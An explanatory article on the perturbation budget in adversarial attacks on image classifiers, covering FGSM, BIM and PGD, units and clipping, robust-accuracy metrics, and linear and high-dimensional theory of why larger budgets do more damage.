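# Perturbation budget and attack strength in adversarial examples

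## The perturbation budget and the attacks that use it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier that was right about the original gets the altered version wrong, often with high confidence. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. Researchers fix ε, run an attack that stays within it, and count how many inputs the model still classifies correctly. Raising ε usually lowers accuracy further, though not always, and the size of the drop depends on the attack, the data and the units of ε.

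### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers called features, and gives each possible class a probability. It predicts the class with the highest probability. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features.

The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the model does on x when the right class is y. Cross-entropy, the common choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to about 2.3 when it falls to 0.1.

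An attack keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input feature increases. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute gradients for the weights, can compute this entire gradient in one pass. The attacker needs full access to the model to run it, a setting called "white-box".

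The attacker also needs a measure of how large a change is. Let δ be the list of changes, one per feature. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A change of 0.1 to each of four features has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2, while a change of 0.2 to a single feature has a norm of 0.2 by both measures. An L-infinity budget therefore lets the attacker change every feature by the full budget at once. When every feature changes by the same amount, the gap between the two norms grows with the number of features, so a change of 0.1 to each of 784 pixels still has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 but an L2 norm of 2.8.

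An L-infinity budget is convenient for benchmarks because it limits each pixel independently, so the same budget can apply at any image resolution. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, applies an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to every model on its ImageNet list, whatever resolution the model works at. An L2 budget would be harder to reuse across resolutions, because doubling an image's height and width doubles the L2 norm of the same per-pixel change.

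### Why there is a budget at all

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an input, so that the correct label stays the same. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the original reason for stating the perturbation budget in the L-infinity norm. Sensors and file formats have limited precision. An image with 8 bits per pixel, for example, discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. They argued that, for problems with well-separated classes, a classifier should therefore give two inputs the same class as long as no feature differs by more than an ε small enough for the sensor or the storage to discard.

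Taken literally, that argument supports only tiny budgets, but the same paper also used much larger ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, it used ε = 0.25, about 64 times the precision limit. The paper justified this budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink" and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also based its budget on human perception. It kept ε at or below 16 on the 0–255 scale in most experiments because viewers see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

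There is also a hard limit on the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can reliably label correctly.

Choosing ε between the precision limit and the grey square means judging how far an input can change before its label stops holding. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes choosing a norm and a radius such that every input within the radius is known beforehand to share the label, and notes that papers choose differently. Its own reference distance is the average L2 change that would turn a training point into a training point of the opposite class. Researchers can rarely check the label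 after an attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) could do so because it used synthetic data, where a formula gives the true class of any input. It counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the true class did not. No such formula exists for photographs, so researchers use a small budget instead of checking the label.

### One step: FGSM

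The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so the method discards the sizes of the gradient's entries and keeps their directions. That is the best possible use of the budget if the loss is linear in the input. Here is the method on an input of four features with values between 0 and 1, an invented gradient, and ε = 0.10:

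| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| ε · sign(gradient) | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| After clipping to 0–1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Change actually made | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The fifth row shows the effect of clipping. A pixel cannot be brighter than white or darker than black, so the attack moves any value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit. The L-infinity norm of the change is still 0.10, but the total movement drops from 0.40 to 0.28 and the L2 norm from 0.20 to about 0.15. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its feature, which is 0.122 without clipping and 0.116 with it. In this case, clipping removed 30% of the movement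 but only 5% of the estimated increase in loss, because the two clipped features had little effect on the loss.

Implementations differ in which label they use to compute the loss, a detail the formula doesn't show. Goodfellow and colleagues used the true label. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) uses the model's own prediction by default. The two labels differ only on inputs the model misclassifies, where the library's version pushes the model away from an answer that was already wrong.

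### Many steps: BIM and PGD

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and then takes one large step. If the loss surface curves along the way, the gradient may point in a different direction by the end of the step. Kurakin and colleagues proposed the basic iterative method (BIM) to address this. BIM takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

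After every step, Clip restricts each feature to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. On the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the attack reach the edge of its budget without too much computation.

In this example, the attack takes four steps with α = 0.04 on the same four-feature input. If the gradient for feature 1 stays positive throughout, the total change to that feature is 0.04 after the first step and 0.08 after the second. The third step would bring it to 0.12, but clipping limits it to 0.10, where it stays. If the gradient for feature 3 is negative at the first step and positive after that, the total change to that feature goes from −0.04 to 0, then to +0.04 and +0.08. The final change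 is within the budget but in the opposite direction from the one FGSM would have made.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update as BIM but writes the clip as a projection, meaning a return to the nearest point of the allowed set. For an L-infinity budget, projection is the same as clipping the change in each feature to ±ε. For an L2 budget, projection scales down any change longer than ε until its length is ε. PGD also starts from a random point within the budget instead of from x, and the attacker can restart it several times and keep the most damaging result. Nicolae and colleagues implement BIM as PGD without the random start.

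Attacks described as PGD "at ε" do not all search equally thoroughly, because their step sizes, step counts and starting points vary. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they trained with 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8 and tested with up to 20 steps. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* used five restarts and 50 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the allowed region several times. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, attacked models that predict the direction of the gold price from charts drawn as images, using 10 steps of ε/10 and no random start. With these settings, a feature reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps, and a single reversal leaves it at 0.8ε.

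### Units

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most software rescales these values to the range 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, after rescaling. Papers use both scales, sometimes on the same page. For example, Mądry and colleagues state ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. On a common scale, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large.

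Many models also standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean μ from each channel or feature and dividing by its standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the values spread. A change of ε in the raw input then becomes ε/σ in the standardised one. Ma gives the full conversion, which divides both the budget and the step size α by σ and moves the valid range from 0–1 to (0 − μ)/σ up to (1 − μ)/σ. A budget of 8/255 becomes 0.125 for a channel with σ = 0.25 and 0.157 for one with σ = 0.20, so the standardised budget can differ between channels. The conversion is easy to forget, and forgetting it has a large effect. Someone who enters 0.031 (8/255) directly into an attack on inputs with σ = 0.25 has allowed a raw change of only 2/255, a quarter of the budget they will report.

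The founding paper already uses ε on different input scales. Besides 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget was about 0.2 standard deviations. For their best-known picture, an attacked ImageNet photograph, they used ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a 0–1 scale the smallest bit would be 0.004, so that network's inputs must have spanned a wider range. Nicolae and colleagues warn users to check the actual range of the data before choosing ε.

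### Budget, applied change and damage

The literature uses "strength" for several things. Nicolae and colleagues call ε the attack strength. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defended models, uses the phrase only for the number of iterations or of queries to the model. Elsewhere, a strong attack is one that does a lot of damage. It helps to distinguish the budget, which is the largest change the attack is allowed to make; the applied change, which is how much the input differs after the attack and clipping; and the damage, which is the effect on the predictions.

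Clipping a perturbed input to the valid range can make the applied change smaller than the budget allows. Under an L2 budget, an attack that scales its perturbation to length ε and then clips ends up with a shorter perturbation. Scaling up to compensate causes more clipping, which requires more scaling. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, showed how to calculate exactly the scale that uses the whole budget. Each feature's distance to the edge of the valid range is known, so the squared length after clipping is a piecewise linear function of the squared scale and can be solved directly. FGSM under an L-infinity budget needs no such correction, because a clipped feature has already moved as far as it can and its unused allowance does not transfer to other features.

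The attack's formula can open a wider gap than clipping does. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared three one-step attacks on small networks they had trained on 1,000 MNIST images. One was FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. The other two keep the gradient's proportions, dividing it by its L2 norm or its L-infinity norm and multiplying by ε. The table below gives results for the middle of their five budgets, on the 0–1 scale. The sizes are averages over 1,000 test images, measured after clipping, and the last column is the drop in accuracy of a network with no adversarial training.

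| Attack | Stated ε | Largest change to a pixel | L2 norm | Total change over all pixels | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 14.3 | 0.232 |
| Gradient scaled by its L2 norm | 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.38 | 5.9 | 0.168 |
| Gradient scaled by its L-infinity norm | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.055 |

The attacks in the first and last rows both stay within the same stated budget, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, but FGSM moves the image more than five times as far in total and reduces the network's accuracy by four times as much. The scaled version changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient by the full budget and every other pixel by a fraction of it. On the four-feature input above, it would have changed the features by 0.100, 0.0125, −0.0375 and −0.0025.

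Even FGSM's total change is well below its nominal total. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.031 would total 24.6, but the measured total was 14.3, presumably because most of an MNIST image is black background and a black pixel cannot get darker. Ismalej and colleagues concede that they matched their attacks on nominal ε by convention, and suggest matching on the applied change in future. Their networks are tiny, but the arithmetic behind the gap does not depend on network size.

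### Measuring the damage

None of these attacks is certain to succeed on a given input, as Kurakin and colleagues stressed, so researchers report results as a share of many inputs. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A stricter, ideal definition counts only the inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks that lack access to the model's internals, notes that computing this ideal exactly is in general intractable. An actual attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so the accuracy measured against it is an upper bound on the ideal figure, and a weak attack can make the model look much more robust than it is.

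Papers define attack success rate in two ways. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark on tabular data, averages over all inputs. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 450 of those, while the other 100 stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 45%, and the success rate is 50% by the first definition and 55% by the second. The second rate always equals one minus robust accuracy. The first is lower, unless the model made no mistakes on clean inputs or the attack leaves it with no correct answers, in which case the two rates are equal.

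Some papers add their own conditions for success. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a check also confirms that the altered image lies within the budget and the valid range. This is a sensible guard against unit or clipping errors.

A model that does well at one budget ε may do badly at another, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends plotting accuracy against the budget. It advises extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which must happen once the budget lets the attacker turn the input into a member of another class. A curve that levels off above zero suggests that the attack was badly applied. To save computing time, the guidelines suggest a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each input. This search assumes that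 an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one, which isn't guaranteed for FGSM because it produces a different point for each ε.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds the same curve from attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation of each input. An input's margin is the size of its true smallest successful perturbation, which is the distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. For inputs that the model classifies correctly when unperturbed, the ideal curve at ε is the share whose margin is larger than ε. Attacks can overestimate a margin but never underestimate it, so a measured curve lies on or above the ideal one.

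## Theory: why a larger budget does more damage

The effect of the budget ε has an exact formula for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products. For neural networks, the formula is only an approximation, and researchers disagree about how good it is. For any classifier, the worst damage possible within a budget never shrinks as the budget grows, although the damage from a particular attack may shrink.

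### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score, w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Suppose the attacker wants to push the score up. The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others: +ε where the weight is positive, −ε where it is negative. That is δ = ε·sign(w). Every feature then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

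ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute weights. If the n weights have mean absolute value m, the sum is mn and the score shifts by εmn, which is the form Goodfellow and colleagues used. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of every change to the input.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3,072. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. A feature of average weight contributes only about 0.0003, but the thousands of contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to a damaging shift.

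Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the contributions mostly cancel when each feature moves by +ε or −ε at random. The average shift is zero, and its typical size is ε times the L2 norm of w. If all the weights have the same absolute size, that is about 0.017 here, and the deliberate shift is √n, or about 55, times larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why training on noisy images protects a network so poorly. A network they trained with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

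### Where FGSM is exactly the worst case

Logistic regression turns the linear score into a probability. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, its loss is

L = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The loss rises as y(w·x + b) falls, so the most damaging change is δ = −εy·sign(w), by the argument above. FGSM produces the same change, because the gradient of the loss with respect to x is −y·q·w, where q is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. Since q is always positive, the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w) at every input. An iterative attack does no better than FGSM, because recomputing the gradient after a small step gives the same direction. The change remains optimal after clipping to the valid range, because each feature still moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss.

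Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s. The error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. No other attack within that budget could have raised the loss more on any of those images.

With three or more classes, FGSM loses this guarantee even if the model has no hidden layers. The gradient becomes a mixture of the classes' weight vectors, weighted by the current probabilities, and its signs can change as the probabilities shift. An exact attack still takes little compute. For each wrong class k, the attacker checks whether ε‖wₖ − w_y‖₁ exceeds the true class's score minus class k's score. If it does for any k, some change within the budget flips the prediction.

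### Networks: slope and curvature

A network's loss is not a simple function of one weighted sum, but close to a given input a Taylor expansion approximates it. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, s its sign, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each feature moves. A full FGSM step then gives

L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε²·sᵀHs

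The middle term is the linear result with the gradient in place of the weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) also gives this result for other norms. Under an L2 budget, for example, the loss rises by about ε times the gradient's L2 norm.

The last term is the curvature of the loss along the direction in which FGSM moves. It grows with the square of ε, so it matters little at small budgets and can dominate at large ones. If sᵀHs is positive, the loss rises faster than the linear estimate. If it is negative, the rise slows, peaks at ε = ‖g‖₁/|sᵀHs|, and vanishes at twice that budget, where the second term exactly cancels the first. Here are the estimates for an invented input with ‖g‖₁ = 20 and sᵀHs = −400:

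| ε | First-order term | Second-order term | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 1.60 | −1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

Negative curvature occurs only in models with hidden layers. In a linear model the cross-entropy loss is convex, so its slope along any straight line never decreases and the loss always rises by at least ε‖g‖₁. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, such a network is exactly linear up to its final softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses this fact to prove that a version of FGSM aimed at a chosen class works when ε is small enough. The loss is also convex within each of these linear regions, so its slope along the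 attack can fall only where the path crosses between regions. For a ReLU network, the H in the formula is therefore best read as an average over many small kinks.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested how well the linear estimate holds by comparing it with the true loss for 512 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. They started from a full FGSM perturbation and set a growing share of its entries to zero, which leaves the L-infinity norm at ε but shrinks the L2 norm. The error of the estimate depended heavily on the L2 norm. It was also much larger along FGSM perturbations than along random ±ε ones, both for an ordinary network and for one trained on PGD examples. The linear estimate is least accurate for full FGSM perturbations because they move every feature by the full budget and so have the largest L2 norm that an L-infinity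 budget allows.

Loss can rise without the answer becoming wrong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant changes its cross-entropy but not its decisions. In their training runs, the test loss began to climb after about 40 passes through the data while the test error was still falling. Comparing ‖g‖₁ between two models can therefore mislead without also comparing how far each model's scores are from a tie.

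### Worst-case damage cannot fall

For any model, let B(ε) be the set of changes δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε and that keep the input x in its valid range. The worst-case loss W(ε) is the largest value of L(x + δ) over all δ in B(ε).

For two budgets ε₁ < ε₂, any change with no entry larger than ε₁ also has no entry larger than ε₂, so B(ε₁) lies inside B(ε₂). The most harmful change at ε₁ is therefore still available at ε₂, so W(ε₂) ≥ W(ε₁).

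The same argument covers misclassification. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define a classifier's adversarial vulnerability as the probability, over inputs, that some change within ε alters the predicted class. If such a change exists for an input at ε₁, it exists at any larger ε₂, so as the budget grows, vulnerability cannot fall and ideal robust accuracy cannot rise. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, the loss or the data, and it also holds for an L2 budget. It does not show how fast the damage grows, and the damage could stay flat over a wide range of budgets.

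The guarantee doesn't hold for specific attacks, which can succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one. FGSM tries only one point per budget. PGD at the larger budget could in principle reach every point it could reach at the smaller one, but it has more space to search in the same number of steps and may miss what it found before. To ensure that measured robust accuracy never rises with ε, a tester can run the attack at several budgets and count an input as broken at ε if any run at ε or below succeeded.

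### How one step can overshoot

Suppose an input has a single feature, x = 0, and the classifier is wrong only when the feature lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The loss rises from x = 0 to a peak at 0.2, then falls. The gradient at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the feature to exactly ε.

| ε | FGSM lands at | Does FGSM succeed? | Does any change within the budget succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No | No |
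| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Yes |

At ε = 0.4 the attack overshoots the band of wrong answers. The model is no safer there than at 0.2, because an attacker with the larger budget can still choose a perturbation of 0.2. An iterative attack with steps of 0.08 would move to 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24. The gradient is negative at 0.24, so the attack would step back to 0.16 and then alternate between these two points, which both lie in the band.

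If enough inputs in a dataset have a band like this, the FGSM curve flattens or even rises while worst-case damage keeps growing. This might explain the nearly flat stretch in the FGSM curves that Kurakin and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

Some real networks have such bands. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on FGSM versions of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, its accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumped and its accuracy against PGD collapsed, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Their plots of cross-sections of the input space showed that a new decision boundary had appeared along the FGSM direction. Small FGSM steps now fooled the network more often than full ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls this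 state "decision boundary distortion", in which the model looks robust at the maximum perturbation but fails at smaller ones.

In a similar run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% as accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Training on FGSM examples had made the network correct at the points where FGSM lands but left it wrong at points on the way there. A network trained without FGSM examples isn't pushed toward this pattern, so its overshoot is likely to be milder.

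### Margins and the shape of the curve

Because the ideal accuracy-budget curve counts the correctly classified inputs whose margin is larger than ε, it falls steeply at budgets where many inputs have their margins and is flat where few do. Equal increases in ε can therefore do very unequal damage. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, with these margins on the 0–255 scale:

| Margin | Images | Robust accuracy at the upper end of the range |
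|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 85% |
| 2 to 4 | 40 | 45% |
| 4 to 8 | 30 | 15% |
| Above 8 | 15 | – |

Doubling the budget ε doubles the shift in a linear model's score, but it does not necessarily double the drop in accuracy. Accuracy falls by 40 percentage points when the budget rises from 2 to 4, but by only 30 more when it rises from 4 to 8, an increase twice as large. Beyond 8, accuracy can fall by at most another 15 points, however large the budget.

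For a linear classifier, the margin is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, the absolute score divided by the largest possible shift in score per unit of budget. With the weights of the CIFAR-10 example, an image with a score of 0.5 has a margin of 0.016 (about 4/255), and one with a score of 2 has a margin of 0.065 (about 17/255). Random ±ε noise would typically shift the score by 0.5 only at ε = 0.9, which is nearly the whole range from black to white. If the data in each class are Gaussian, the scores are too, and the whole curve has an exact formula.

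A first-order estimate of a network's margin is the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the L1 norm of that gap's gradient. Multiplying both scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so it is safer for comparing models than the loss gradient alone. Curvature can make the true margin larger or smaller than the estimate.

### More features, more damage

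Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that damage grows more slowly than the formula εmn suggests. The formula makes damage proportional to the number of features, n, only if m stays fixed, but m shrinks as n rises. Before training, practitioners normally draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that the spread of its output doesn't depend on that number. With d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d in size, so the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all d weights, grows like d × 1/√d = √d.

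If a single neuron has d inputs scaled to a mean square of 1, and its weights are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, its output is typically around 1, whatever d is. The L1 norm of the weights is about 0.8√d, or 44 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 354 for a 256 × 256 one. A budget of 0.03 per input, in these scaled units, can therefore shift the output by up to 1.3 for the small image and 10.6 for the large one. The shift grows with √d, so it is 8 times as large for an image with 64 times as many inputs.

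Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule carries over to deep ReLU networks at initialisation, both fully connected and convolutional. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each hidden neuron has a ReLU that blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through the same layer twice.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs.
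- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights at the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input feature has the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional ones nearly do, apart from effects at the image's edges.

More paths from each input to the output would otherwise mean larger gradients, but the standard variance of the weights cancels this effect exactly, so the result doesn't depend on the network's architecture. The theorems don't cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break the assumption about variance. Replacing strided layers with average pooling reduces the gradients.

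Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so the rule has to be tested experimentally. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and PGD attacks at a fixed ε succeeded more often on the larger images. Clean accuracy did not depend on size. Training on PGD examples reduced this growth in the gradient norm and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

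Copying pixels adds no information to an image, only more features for an attacker to change, so these results suggest that the extra vulnerability comes from the classifier rather than the data. A second experiment shrank real 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs and found essentially the same dependence on size. However, the experiments on image size used a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, which is a fifth of one grey level in an 8-bit image and about 39 times smaller than 8/255. The first-order term is likely to dominate at such a small budget, so the results are good evidence that the gradient grows but weak evidence about the damage at the budgets that benchmarks use.

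Other theorems about random networks give the same scale. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks, following the gradient for an L2 distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the plain gradient is enough for wide two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to fully connected networks with several layers.

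Bubeck and colleagues argue that a small step can change the sign of a random network's output. For a d-dimensional input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, so a step of constant length is enough to change the sign if the gradient doesn't change much along the way. With smooth activation functions, the curvature is only of order 1/√d, so the gradient hardly changes over that step. In 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, so the step is small compared with the input.

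### The dispute over the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. Earlier researchers had attributed them to extreme nonlinearity. In Goodfellow and colleagues' account, popular networks are designed to stay close to linear because this makes them easier to train, so many small changes to the input add up as they do in the linear model.

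Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They built an algorithm that splits the straight line between two inputs into the exact pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and to lines of the same length in random directions. They reasoned that if the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. Instead, the FGSM lines crossed many pieces, and usually more than the random lines did. On one of their two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), the median ratio of pieces on the FGSM line to pieces on the random line was 1.36 for normally trained networks, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. They concluded that this falsified the explanation's fundamental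 assumption.

They had refuted a strict version of the linear explanation, and they conceded that it only requires the gradient to stay reasonably constant along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues had never shown a single linear piece either. Their plot of a network's scores for one handwritten 4, as ε varies, visibly contains several. The scores along a path can stay nearly linear even if it crosses a thousand pieces, as long as the slope barely changes from one to the next. Bubeck and colleagues prove that this happens in wide random ReLU networks, where the gradient changes abruptly at very small scales but the function is almost linear over the length of the attack.

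Sotoudeh and Thakur's other measurement is harder to dismiss. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. With a difference that large, the tangent at the original image predicts the size of the damage poorly. It is less clear whether it also gives FGSM a poor direction, because the rise in loss equals ε times the average slope along the path, where the slope at each point is the local gradient's dot product with s. A 250% difference could mean that a later gradient is 3.5 times the original, which makes the attack work better than predicted, or −1.5 times the original, which undoes it.

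If the comparison used the gradient of the loss, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's description suggests, part of the change would appear even in a linear model. In logistic regression, the gradient's size is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, so an attack that raises this probability from 1% to 90% makes the gradient 90 times larger without changing its direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined only lines that ended in a misclassification, so FGSM had found a useful direction in every case despite the kinks.

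Later measurements partly support both sides. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found larger linearisation errors along FGSM directions, which agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which is 1 if the two always point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. At ε = 8/255, alignment was 0.85 for an untrained 18-layer network. In their FGSM-trained network, it was 0.95 until catastrophic overfitting, then dropped to 0.05 within one pass through the data. Before the drop, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots in which a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundaries look roughly straight within the budget, although each plot shows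 only two of 3,072 dimensions.

A network is not linear between an image and its adversarial version. All of these measurements fit a weaker claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues had also made: the perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε. On that account, the first-order term explains why small changes to thousands of features add up and why a larger budget usually does more damage. It does not reliably predict how much more, and the prediction gets worse as ε grows. The gradient alignment figures also suggest that a network's linearity depends on how it was trained and on the size of the budget.

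## Theory: how variance and class separation change the effect

The damage from a budget ε also depends on how far apart the classes are and how widely the inputs vary within each class. When each class follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the classifier is linear, the error under attack has an exact formula. According to this formula, lower variance can make the same budget more or less damaging, depending on how the distance between the classes changes.

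### The error formula

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) studies two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The average input is w* in the positive class and −w* in the negative class, where w* is a list of d numbers, one per feature. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For an input x, a classifier with weights w predicts the sign of the score w·x.

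Take an input from the positive class. Its score is Gaussian with mean w·w* and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, because the variances of independent noise terms add up. The attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, as for any linear score. The classifier is then wrong if the noise in the score falls below ε‖w‖₁ − w·w*. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than t, the error is

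error(ε) = Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − w·w*) / (σ‖w‖₂))

The result is the same for the negative class by symmetry. This error includes the mistakes the classifier makes without an attack, so subtracting it from one gives robust accuracy.

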